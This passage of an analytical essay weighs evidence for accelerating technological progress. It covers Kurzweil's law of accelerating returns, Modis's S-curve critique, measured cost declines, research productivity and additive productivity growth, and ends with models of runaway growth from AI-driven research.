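where *a* is a constant. This is plain exponential growth, the case *p* = 1 of the general growth equation. The exponent is 1 because Kurzweil assumes that a unit of computing power adds as much to knowledge late in the process as it did at the start. If discoveries get harder to make, the exponent drops below 1 and the percentage growth rate falls.

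For the fifth step he lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, at a rate *n*:

dW/dt = a·e^(nt)·W

Now the percentage growth rate rises exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. His printed solution has the rate rising only linearly, apparently because of an algebra slip, since his equations do give what he describes. Growth keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity at a finite date. The weak point is that spending on computers can't outgrow the economy for ever, so the extra acceleration has to stop unless the whole economy accelerates as well.

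Kurzweil thinks the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the 21st century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives that figure. Continuous doubling gives about 15,000, but the difference hardly affects his point. A bigger problem is that a "year of progress" depends on how often one paradigm replaces another, and someone has to decide which replacements count.

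### Cosmic history and the date

Kurzweil treats computing as part of a single process in which biological evolution was the first stage and technology is the second. The first cells took billions of years to develop, and the body plans of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions. *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years, and early technologies such as fire tens of thousands. By the year 1000, a major shift in technology took only a century or two. *Kurzweil's Law* (2004) links the two stages through what he calls indirection, in which evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use technology to create more of it.

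Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* extends the story in both directions, dividing the history of the universe into six epochs, from physics and chemistry to a last one in which intelligence spreads from Earth and the universe "wakes up". Fisher and Severini point out that in the book the spread of order has become the meaning and purpose of technological change. Many critics complain that this is religion. However, the strong argument depends on the growth curve, which someone could accept without accepting the purpose.

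The same book dates the singularity to 2045. Kurzweil calculated that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times as great as all the human intelligence of his own day. He chose that threshold, and 2045 is when the rising curve crosses it, not when anything becomes infinite.

Kurzweil is right that the choice of threshold has a fairly small effect on the forecast dates. He estimated in 2001 that a hundredfold error in the brain's computing power would shift a date by about six years. Errors in the growth rate matter far more. Under his 2001 formula, $1,000 buys the computing power of all human brains combined by 2049, after about 56 doublings from the year 2000. At one doubling a year, this would take until 2056, and at one every two years, until 2112.

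In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and in talks and interviews since, Kurzweil kept his two best-known dates: 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. Sam Kean, a science writer who reviewed the book in *We Are the Borg*, accepted that many of the predictions could happen "someday" but thought the book's main fault was insisting that they are near. The 2024 version of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is more modest than the cosmic one. It concerns information technologies, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design.

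### Adding up three S-curves

The weak step in the law is the fourth, from a succession of S-curves to an exponential. Suppose a measure of performance starts at 1 and three technologies follow one another. Each adds an S-curve to the total and has nearly reached its ceiling when the next takes off.

*Total performance after each of three successive S-curves (illustrative figures)*

| Ceilings of the three curves | Years each one takes | Total after each | Average yearly growth during each |
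|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 90, 900 | 20, 20, 20 | 10, 100, 1,000 | 12%, 12%, 12% |
| 9, 9, 9 | 20, 20, 20 | 10, 19, 28 | 12%, 3%, 2% |
| 9, 90, 900 | 20, 40, 80 | 10, 100, 1,000 | 12%, 6%, 3% |
| 9, 90, 900 | 20, 10, 5 | 10, 100, 1,000 | 12%, 26%, 58% |

A new technology takes over on schedule in every row, but only the top row grows exponentially. The second grows linearly, the third slows down, and the fourth grows faster than exponentially. For exponential growth, the ceilings must rise by a constant factor at regular intervals, or in bigger jumps at proportionally longer intervals. Having successors doesn't guarantee this, so Kurzweil's fourth step assumes what is in dispute.

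He would answer that feedback supplies the constant factor, since each technology provides better tools for making the next. But better tools don't determine how high the next ceiling is, which depends a lot on physics and economics. Jets roughly doubled the cruising speed of airliners around 1960, and Concorde doubled it again. But Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and today's airliners, though designed with far better computers, are about as fast as those of the 1960s.

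In computing, the historical record does fit the top row, or even the bottom one, but it contains only four handovers, all in one industry. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier suspected Kurzweil of choosing points to fit his curves. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* that adding more machines only made the trend clearer, and asked whether anyone imagined that a calculating device from 1901 offered better value than those of 2001. His reply is a good answer to the charge that he picked convenient computers, but it doesn't address the complaint in *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* that he picked convenient technologies and left out many that broke his law.

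### Modis and the larger S-curve

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) believes that the succession also has a ceiling. He starts with rabbits in a fenced field, whose numbers follow a logistic curve, and holds that ideas, products and technologies spread in the same way.

Kurzweil had already addressed the comparison with rabbits in 2001. He agreed that a species in a new habitat reaches a limit, but argued that an evolutionary process creates its own resources. In his view, each stage supplies more powerful tools for the next, while human ingenuity and changing markets keep offering new directions. The two men therefore disagree about whether technology resembles a population of rabbits or the evolution of new species.

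Modis replies that series of S-curves level off too. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases the waves added up to one big S-curve. This shows that a succession of S-curves can run out, but he chose easy cases. The number of stable elements and the size of Italy are fixed, while the number of useful inventions has no such obvious limit.

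Modis also offers a way to tell how far a larger S-curve has progressed. In his model, the small curves last longest around the middle of the large one and get shorter toward both ends. When product generations start getting shorter, he infers that the technology behind them is nearing exhaustion. If a computer maker changes its models three times as often as before, the technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil also sees intervals shortening, but takes this as evidence of acceleration. We can't tell who is right from the length of the intervals alone, because the answer depends on how much each new generation adds, an amount that shrinks in Modis's model and grows in Kurzweil's.

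For technology as a whole, Modis used 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that they were equally important and that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so a short gap means rapid change. He fitted an exponential and an S-curve. The exponential predicted the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, followed by one every six days in 2022 and infinite change within another year. The S-curve predicted them in 2033, 2078 and 2146, with the fastest change of all time in the mid-1990s, which would mean that baby boomers will have seen more change than anyone before or after them.

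The exponential fit has plainly failed, though Kurzweil never relied on it for his date, and Modis warned that the fit could be off by more than 20 years. The S-curve may also be wrong. If the large language models of 2022 count as the next milestone, it came 13 years later than the exponential predicted and 11 years earlier than the S-curve predicted.

### What Kurzweil gave up in reply

Kurzweil replied to Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* in the same volume. He complained that he had made the same point about S-curves himself, in almost the same language, and that Modis kept confusing single paradigms with the trend that spans them. He called most of Modis's examples irrelevant because GDP, car accidents, AIDS cases and nuclear power are not information technologies. He also rejected the number of internet users as a basic measure, because "the number of people doing anything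 is going to saturate". He preferred calculations per second per constant dollar, and saw no slowdown in that measure. He also cited a benchmark planning problem that got 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about a thousand, and better algorithms for the rest.

This is a strong defence of exponential growth in computing, but it considerably weakens his broader case. In 2001 he wrote that the law "applies to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process", and used the number of computers on the internet as an example. His 2005 book included an exponential chart of American GDP. By 2012 he applied the law to the price and capacity of information technologies, and not to GDP. The narrower law is easier to defend, but it is no longer a claim that technology as a whole grows exponentially.

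Kurzweil extends his argument to technology as a whole by claiming that other fields turn into information technologies. For example, medicine should begin to improve at the pace of computing once researchers can read genomes and simulate drugs. Part of medicine may, but clinical trials would still take years, as in Kapoor and colleagues' example.

Kurzweil also wrote in the reply that the laws of physics leave room for a "trillions fold" improvement in the price-performance of computing. Taken literally, this figure is awkward for his case, because a trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings. At one doubling a year from 2012, that room would run out in the early 2050s, soon after he expected the singularity.

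### Modis's own ceilings

Modis has to justify the ceilings he draws, just as Kurzweil has to justify leaving them out. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) announced that the internet's boom years were over, and gave the share of Americans online as 68%. In his 2012 account of the same work, the American S-curve had already reached its ceiling at 72%.

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026), 74% of American adults were online by 2007, 90% by 2019 and 97% this year. Modis was right that growth would slow. The share rose by about three points a year from 2000 to 2007, and by a little more than one point a year over the next twelve years. But his ceiling was too low. Although he counted the whole population and Pew counts adults, that difference can't account for a gap of 25 points.

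His forecast was worse for countries outside the United States and the European Union, where he expected internet use to level off at 33% within ten years. APNIC's *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026) gives about 6 billion users in a world of 8.3 billion. Even if everyone in the US and EU is online, so are nearly 70% of people elsewhere.

Modis expected American GDP to grow more and more slowly from 2013. It grew by about 2.4% a year over the following twelve years, against 1.8% in the twelve before, which included the financial crisis. His forecasts of world population depended heavily on the choice of data. He got a ceiling of 9 billion from 20th-century figures and 1.75 trillion from figures going back to the time of Christ, though he admitted that a forecast for the year 2700 was closer to fiction. His method has worked at least once. He fitted a curve to data up to 1988 and predicted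 that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths in the 1990s, when others feared far worse, and it levelled off at about that share.

Modis had already allowed for later growth in internet use by saying that a new S-curve can begin after a lull of about a decade. This is very close to Kurzweil's third step. Modis can add another curve when a trend exceeds its ceiling, much as Kurzweil can expect another paradigm to revive a trend that slows. Neither theory is much use as a forecast until its author says in advance how high the next curve will go.

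### Milestones and memory

The price-performance evidence covers only computing. Kurzweil's argument that everything accelerates, from the first cells to the internet, rests on lists of milestones, most of which came from Modis. Kurzweil presented 15 lists as independent sources. Modis says that one list came to him without dates, so he added them himself, and that another consisted of his own guesses. A third was the average of the others, which Kurzweil had added as if it were a new source. Of the remaining twelve, one was a biology professor's class assignment from the internet.

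Twelve independent lists could still share a bias. People remember recent events better than remote ones, so any list written today will contain disproportionately many recent events. Modis raises this possibility about his own work. When a woman told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether people in a thousand years would know what either one was. He concedes that the whole exponential pattern could arise just because events seem less important the longer ago they happened.

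The choice of events can make history seem to speed up toward the present. Suppose someone picks events from 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago because they stand out at each distance. The gaps between them shrink from 400 to 200 to 100 years. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made the same point in The Technium about Kurzweil's chart, which plots the time to the next event against the time before the present. Extended to today, the line puts the singularity at "now", but if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

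Kurzweil's *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) says that Kelly has misread the metaphor. The singularity is like the event horizon around a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see, and has nothing to do with a point of infinity. This clarifies the word but doesn't answer Kelly's objection to the chart, which was that the crowding depends on when somebody draws it. Kurzweil runs into similar trouble when he gives successive steps of progress as 14 years and then seven, which Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, says leads quickly to absurdity. If the steps keep halving, infinitely many of them fit in before 2028.

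Comparing lists of milestones made at different times could show whether the acceleration is real or an effect of fading memory. If it is real, lists from 1900 and 2000 should converge on the same date. If it comes from memory, each list should converge on a date around its author's own lifetime. Henry Adams, writing in 1909, arrived at 1921. This is weak evidence for the memory explanation, since it is only one case and his rule was odd.

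A defender of Kurzweil can fairly answer that forgetfulness doesn't explain the oldest gaps between milestones. Fossils show that life on Earth consisted of single cells for well over a billion years. The objection mostly weakens the evidence from the last few thousand years, where people compiling lists of milestones have the most freedom to choose what to include.

### Acceleration without the cosmos

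In his comment on Modis's chapter, Vinge wrote that at the largest scales he had only intuition and hope. For him, the singularity is the rise of superhuman intelligence, and the critical question is how much computing and software that requires. If he is right, the history of technology in general hardly matters. Later versions of the argument have mostly taken the same approach, attributing technological growth to AI where Kurzweil attributed it to evolution.

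Altman's essay "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021) argues from the cost of labour rather than from cosmic history. As AI and robots take over more of the work, the goods that people now make should get cheaper, and smart machines should help to make smarter ones. Altman invites readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate, a $400,000 house would cost about $390 after 20 years. Land is a large exception. Altman's own example of a cheap house has robots building it on land that the buyer already owns, and he proposes a tax on land because its supply is fixed.

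Altman was more specific in "Three Observations" (2025), where he wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on it, that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of linearly rising intelligence is "super-exponential". If the first claim is right, intelligence rises only linearly when resources grow exponentially. All the runaway growth would then be in value, and he gives the least evidence for that claim. "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025) calls progress "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and says that the takeoff has started. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

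Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, keeps more of Kurzweil's history. It argues that technologies arrive in waves that come increasingly close together, but it attributes this to demand and falling costs rather than to Kurzweil's cosmic order. The claim that the waves are speeding up again depends on a list, this time of general-purpose technologies such as farming, printing and electricity. Suleyman cites a count of only 24 in all of human history, so adding or dropping two or three recent ones would noticeably change the apparent pace.

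Mustafa Suleyman has since put more emphasis on limiting AI and on forecasts with specific dates. In "Towards Humanist Superintelligence" (November 2025), he argued for very advanced AI that stays within bounds set by people, which suggests that the course of technology depends more on human decisions than on a law. Three months later he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. That forecast doesn't depend on a theory of history.

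## Measured rates of technological progress

Kurzweil's best evidence came from computing, and his claims about everything else depended on lists of milestones. Cost records are a better test, because they exist for many technologies and nobody has to decide which inventions mattered. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to plastics, beer and milk. They used whatever records they could find, so more than half of the technologies are chemicals, and many of those series stop in 1972, when the Boston Consulting Group published them in a book.

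Costs fell for 53 of the 66 technologies by enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. A constant percentage decline is a reasonable approximation for these 53, so exponential improvement is not limited to computing. But the rate of decline differs enormously between technologies.

*How fast costs fell in ten technologies (calculated from Farmer and Lafond's average rates)*

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
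|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
| Memory chips | 36% | 18 months |
| Laser diodes | 30% | 23 months |
| Polyester fibre | 11% | 6 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 8% | 9 years |
| PVC | 7% | 10 years |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years |

The median rate of improvement among the 53 technologies is about 7% a year. Only the top five in the table improved faster than polyester fibre, and no technology in the sample has a rate between 11% and 30%. Over 20 years, the cost of a technology improving at the median rate falls by a factor of about four, while the cost of transistors at their historical rate falls by a factor of 22,000. Both declines are exponential, but Moore's law is one of the most extreme cases on record, which makes it a poor template for technology in general.

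The 13 technologies that did not clearly improve include petrol, cane sugar and nuclear power. Some of those records cover only about ten years, so a slow improvement might not show up. Short records do not explain the result for coal, which Farmer and Lafond discuss separately. Its inflation-adjusted price has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Cost records also leave out improvements in quality, such as how much better a television from 2000 is than one from 1960. Correcting for this would raise some of the slow rates, but not nearly to those of transistors.

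The historical record supports the first premise, that computing hardware has improved exponentially. Studies of computers over the whole 20th century even find improvement slightly faster than exponential. In 2001 Kurzweil assumed that computing power per dollar was doubling about every year, but more recent growth has been slower. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the performance per dollar of AI chips was rising by about 30% a year, doubling roughly every two and a half years. This is still exponential growth, and much faster than the improvement in plastics.

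### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond also measured how far ahead such trends can be trusted. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate rather than cancel out. They put themselves at each past date in turn, estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. In the simplest version of the model, the average squared error in the logarithm of the cost is

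K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

*K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *m* the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and *τ* the number of years ahead. The *τ* term comes from new shocks, and the *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated trend. New shocks cause most of the forecast error until the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, after which the trend error contributes more. The model matched the real errors well after Farmer and Lafond allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next.

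A forecasting error that looks large can be harmless if the trend is steep. With 37 yearly changes as data, the simple formula gives a typical error for transistors of a factor of 2.4 after ten years. Their cost is expected to fall about 150-fold in that time, so the error amounts to less than two years of progress. For aluminium, the typical error is about a third, but the expected fall is only 18%, so a forecaster can't be sure that the metal will get cheaper.

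Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. The trend implied that the price would fall from 82 cents per watt in 2013 to a little over 25 cents by 2024. It fell faster, and the wholesale price in 2024 was closer to 10 cents.

These error rates probably understate the errors a real forecaster would make, because Farmer and Lafond looked at each technology's full record before dropping the 13 that had failed to improve. A forecaster choosing technologies in advance would have included a few of those. The test also stops at 20 years, so it doesn't support a claim that any trend will continue indefinitely.

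### Time or production

Moore's law, in the general form that Farmer and Lafond tested, makes cost fall exponentially with time. An older rule ties it to production. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number ever made doubles. As a formula, which *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) calls a power law, this is

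cost = a × Q^(−w)

where *Q* is cumulative production, *a* the cost of the first unit, and *w* a constant that differs between products. Ford's Model T followed the rule quite well.

Béla Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues compared Wright's law with Moore's and four other formulas in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production data for 62 technologies to make forecasts from past dates. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's close behind. The square root of the error in the logarithm of the cost grew linearly, by about 2.5% a year, so doubling the forecast horizon roughly quadrupled the error. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly better, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

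Wright's law and Moore's law perform almost equally well because production tends to grow exponentially, as Nagy and colleagues found. If *Q* grows at a rate *g*, Wright's formula implies that cost falls at the constant rate *w* × *g*, which is Moore's law. The two can give different predictions only when production stops growing exponentially.

Moore's law and Wright's law would give very different forecasts if production stopped growing exponentially. If each doubling of cumulative production takes three years and cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year. If yearly output then levels off, the next three 20% cuts take roughly 4, 9 and 17 years. Under Wright's law, exponential improvement therefore needs an exponentially growing market. This fits Suleyman's explanation of growth by demand and falling costs much better than his suggestion that growth is inherent in technology.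 However, we can't tell from the records whether production causes the improvement, since cheaper products also sell more.

### The rising cost of steady progress

A steady rate of improvement can also hide a growing effort to maintain it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured that effort. Their starting point is an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

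Research productivity is the percentage growth that each effective researcher produces. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so a pay rise doesn't count as more research.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" presents computer chips as its clearest case. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year from the early 1970s, while the number of researchers needed to keep this up rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor, halving about every ten years.

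Corn and soybean yields kept rising, but no faster than before, while research to improve the seeds grew more than 20-fold between 1969 and 2009. By that measure of effort, research productivity halved in less than ten years for both crops. A broader measure of agricultural research gives a slower decline. For new drugs, research effort rose about ninefold from 1970 and productivity fell about fivefold. Bloom and colleagues also looked at the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease, where the decline in productivity depends heavily on how they count research. For all cancers together, the decline is slight if they count publications and steep if they count clinical trials.

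Falling research productivity in particular fields, such as corn and chips, is consistent with Kurzweil's view, because he expects each technology to run out of potential and progress to move to new fields. But Bloom and colleagues also found a decline across the American economy as a whole, which includes any new fields. From the 1930s to the 2000s, research effort rose about 23-fold and research productivity fell about 41-fold, halving roughly every 13 years. The economy's overall productivity ended up growing at a little over half its earlier rate. They also found that research productivity fell within most individual firms.

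Falling research productivity doesn't necessarily mean that progress is slowing, because the growth rate is the product of research productivity and research effort. If research productivity halves every 13 years while research effort doubles every 13 years, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. Research effort rose fast enough to offset the entire decline in research productivity for chips, and most of the decline in the economy as a whole.

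Fisher and Severini report the 13-year figure correctly, but they write that Bloom and colleagues' article highlights the end of Moore's law as a sign of a general slowdown, and that growth rates in farming and cancer research have fallen sharply. Bloom and colleagues chose Moore's law because it still held in their data, and the steady doubling of chip density makes the rising research effort easy to see. The sharp falls are in research productivity, while growth in crop yields fell much less or not at all. Fisher and Severini also say that transformationalists would expect research productivity to double, but with constant research effort, constant research productivity is enough for exponential growth.

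The results still count against Kurzweil's stronger claim that the growth rate itself rises. In his second equation, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to spending. He meant spending on computers, whereas Bloom and colleagues counted research, but they found that an 18-fold increase in chip research did not raise the growth rate.

Increasing effort also cannot make up the difference indefinitely. Effort that doubles every 13 years grows about 200-fold in a century. The United States has roughly 1.6 million researchers, so it would need more than 300 million after a century, close to its entire present population. Unless AI can do the research, exponential growth that depends on hiring more people will eventually slow down.

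### Which benchmark

The finding depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that benchmark, fairly, because a 35% improvement to a modern chip adds far more transistors than a 35% improvement did in 1971. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) notes that the number of transistors added per researcher has risen greatly. If transistor counts grow 35% a year for four decades while the number of researchers grows 18-fold, the increase per researcher is about 9,000-fold. Whether chip research has become 18 times less productive or 9,000 times more productive therefore depends on whether progress is measured in percentages or in transistors added.

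For the economy as a whole, changing the benchmark makes less difference than one might expect, and Philippon's own results show why. Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, studied total factor productivity, which is the usual measure of technology for a whole economy. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* explains it as a technology multiplier that makes labour and capital more productive. Economists can't observe it directly. In the standard formula

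Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

they measure output *Y*, capital *K* and labour *L*, assume a value of about 0.3 for *α*, and call whatever is left over *A*.

Growth theory has assumed since the 1950s that productivity, *A*, grows exponentially. Philippon finds that it grows by a constant amount each year. If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. That increase was 2.45% of the 1947 level but is less than 1% of the current level. Adding 0.0245 a year gives 2.8 for 2019, close to the actual figure, while compounding at 2.45% gives 5.7. In the general growth equation, Philippon's exponent *p* is 0, and the exponential model's is 1.

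He tested both models by fitting them to data from 1947 to 1983 and using each to predict the next 36 years. They fitted the early data about equally well, but the exponential model's predictions were much too high. Across 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were about 30% larger than the additive model's, and the gap was wider for the years after 1950.

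Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, repeated the comparison, updating the probability of each model as the data came in. (This is Callum Jones, not the Jones who worked with Bloom.) They initially gave the exponential model a 90% probability. The additive model's probability stayed around 10% until about the 1970s and was close to 100% by 2022. Taiwan and South Korea also grew additively, even in years that people called miraculous. The result for China was unclear because its productivity was stagnant before 1980 and then rose strongly.

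If productivity has risen by the same amount each year since the 1930s while research effort has grown 23-fold, each researcher now adds about a twenty-third as much as one did in the 1930s. Ideas have become harder to find by either benchmark, and Philippon agrees that his model does not explain why.

### Objections to additive growth

Whether productivity growth is linear depends on how technology is defined. Philippon's linear series includes the effects of better education, and when he removes them, productivity grows more slowly than linearly. If technology instead multiplies only labour, so that output is K^α × (A·L)^(1−α), the series that excludes education is linear and the one that includes it curves slightly upward. None of these versions is exponential.

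Even on Philippon's account, living standards rise faster than linearly. Better technology makes more capital worth buying, so output per hour rises roughly as *A* to the power 1.4. Yearly income gains keep growing, so a person who lived through a century of this could reasonably call it rapid progress, even though the percentage growth rate drifts toward zero.

Rejecting an exponent of 1 also doesn't establish that the exponent is 0. Jones and colleagues say they could not reject models that curve upward more gently than the exponential. In a later version of the article, they call American growth "conditionally additive" and describe the figures from other countries only as consistent with this.

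The breaks between eras matter most for transformationalists. Philippon finds that the yearly gain in productivity jumped in Britain around 1650 and 1830, and in the United States around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. As a share of productivity at the time, the new yearly gain was 0.35% in 1650, 0.82% in 1830 and 3.26% in 1930. Growth slows in percentage terms within each era, but each era has started with faster growth than the last. Over four centuries, this looks more like acceleration than a straight line. The pattern rests on only three breaks in two countries, and Philippon had to estimate the early figures from income per person, using what he calls "heroic assumptions".

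Somebody who expects AI to transform the economy could therefore accept all of Philippon's results and still predict a fourth break. He allows for this when he writes that exponential growth in services seems nearly impossible "short of a true AI revolution". He estimates from the historical record that the chance of a new era is 0.5% to 1% a year, or 12% to 22% over 25 years. A much higher estimate would have to be based on evidence about AI itself rather than on the history of productivity.

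### The slowdown and the bottlenecks

The recent slowdown in productivity growth puzzles economists who expect constant percentage growth. Output per hour in American business grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, with a faster period in between, around 2000. Most other rich countries slowed down too. Much of the American slowdown disappears on Philippon's benchmark of constant yearly gains, because a constant gain is a falling percentage of a rising level. The slowdowns in Japan and the euro area remain, because their yearly gains fell by more than half after 1990. Denmark's yearly gains held steady and Sweden's increased.

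Chips improved very quickly throughout this period, but they didn't speed up growth across the whole economy, partly because a technology's effect on growth depends on its share of spending. If computers account for 2% of spending and get 30% cheaper in a year, the economy saves 0.6%. For growth to speed up, the fast-improving part has to become a bigger share of spending, but falling prices often make that share smaller.

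Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson propose a further reason in *Bottlenecks* (2024). An industry usually needs several of its suppliers to improve together. A carmaker with far better electronics but the same batteries can't do much with the electronics. They compared American industries by how unevenly productivity had grown among their suppliers, and found that industries with more uneven suppliers had slower productivity growth. They estimate that American manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if progress had stayed as even as it was from 1977 to 1987. This is a very large effect to infer from a statistical association, and the estimate covers only manufacturing. But uneven progress among suppliers would explain how rapid progress in one sector can coexist with mediocre growth overall.

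Preliminary estimates by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show that in major American sectors the productivity of capital has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour and general efficiency combined. They conclude that automation has helped growth mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. The work that machines can't yet do then holds back overall growth.

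It is too early to tell from these records whether AI has changed the rate of technological progress. On Philippon's trend, output per hour should now be growing by about 1.2% a year, so a long run of years well above that would suggest a new era. Philippon estimates that telling the additive and exponential models apart takes at least ten years of forecasts, and the data in the newest test end in 2022, before most businesses had used a language model.

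The evidence for exponential growth is much weaker for technology as a whole than for hardware. Exponential growth holds only for many separate technologies, which improve at different rates, and some technologies show no measurable improvement. Their combined progress across an economy has been slower than exponential for decades, despite an enormous increase in research. Runaway growth would therefore break with the measured trend, and the case for it has to rest on the effects of machines taking over research.

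## When research feedback produces runaway growth

Fisher and Severini sort the possible futures of technology into three worlds, depending on whether innovations or bottlenecks multiply faster. In the stagnation world bottlenecks multiply faster, and each innovation takes more time and effort than the last. In the steady-state world the two stay in balance. In the singularity world innovations multiply faster, and each one reduces the time and effort needed for the next. Fisher and Severini describe growth in this world as exponential, and they place the intelligence explosion and Kurzweil's law there.

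However, their own assumptions already make growth exponential in the steady state. They assume that each innovation adds to technology in proportion to the technology that already exists. In the steady state, innovations arrive at a constant pace because rising difficulty cancels out the extra innovations that a more advanced world would otherwise produce. If ten arrive every year and each adds 0.2%, technology grows by about 2% a year for as long as the balance lasts. The singularity world requires runaway growth, whereas people in the steady-state world would see a long exponential trend such as Moore's law. Such a trend therefore doesn't by itself suggest that the singularity world is coming.

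The three worlds are hard to test as described because nobody can count bottlenecks. Economists describe the same competing effects with an equation whose terms they can at least try to estimate.

### The equation for new ideas

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard version in 1995:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·R^λ

*A* is the level of technology. In models of AI research it usually means software efficiency, which is how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing. The left side is the speed at which *A* improves, *R* is research effort, and *θ* is a positive constant that sets the overall pace.

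The exponent *φ* describes how existing technology affects further progress. If it is 1, a fixed research team improves technology by the same percentage every year. If it is 0, the team adds the same amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks. Economists say ideas are getting harder to find whenever *φ* is below 1. The exponent *λ* accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work and normally lies between 0 and 1. At *λ* = 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress about 62% faster.

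The equation's prediction depends on where the research effort comes from. If effort stays constant, the equation is the general growth equation with *p* = *φ*, so growth runs away only if *φ* is above 1. That would require a team of fixed size to improve technology by a larger percentage every year, and the long records for chips, crops and medicines show nothing like that.

If people do the research and their number grows at a constant rate *n*, technology settles into exponential growth (for *φ* below 1) at the rate

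n × λ/(1 − φ)

With *φ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.7, research effort that grows by 5% a year produces technology that grows by 7% a year. Technology grows steadily because the research workforce does, and its growth would slow if the workforce grew more slowly.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A* and the equation becomes

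dA/dt = constant × A^(φ+λ)

With AI researchers, growth runs away whenever *φ* + *λ* exceeds 1. The exponents that gave steady 7% growth with human researchers add up to 1.2, so they would give runaway growth with AI researchers.

*AI software efficiency as a multiple of its starting level, if it begins by growing at 100% a year, continuously compounded*

| Year | φ + λ = 0.8 | φ + λ = 1 | φ + λ = 1.2 |
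|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,100 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

When the exponents add up to 0.8, the growth rate falls from the start and has halved by year 5. When they add up to 1.2, the formula reaches infinity in year 5. Even the slowing case produces a 32-fold improvement in five years, which could change a great deal without any runaway growth.

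So the strong argument's fourth premise is false as a general rule. Exponential growth becomes runaway growth only if technology starts to supply its own research effort and does so strongly enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the related point that the threshold depends on whether gains in research ability outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress. No particular level of intelligence guarantees that an AI system will cross it, because even a highly intelligent system could fall short if the remaining problems were hard enough.

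If *A* is efficiency, the model also leaves out improvements in the AI's intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the equation then describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with more and more copies of a researcher whose intelligence stays the same. Ord treats this as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

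### The arguments of Good, Chalmers and Davidson

In 1965, Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He concluded, without using an equation, that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replies that the explosion may not follow if improvements get harder to find or if some other input runs short.

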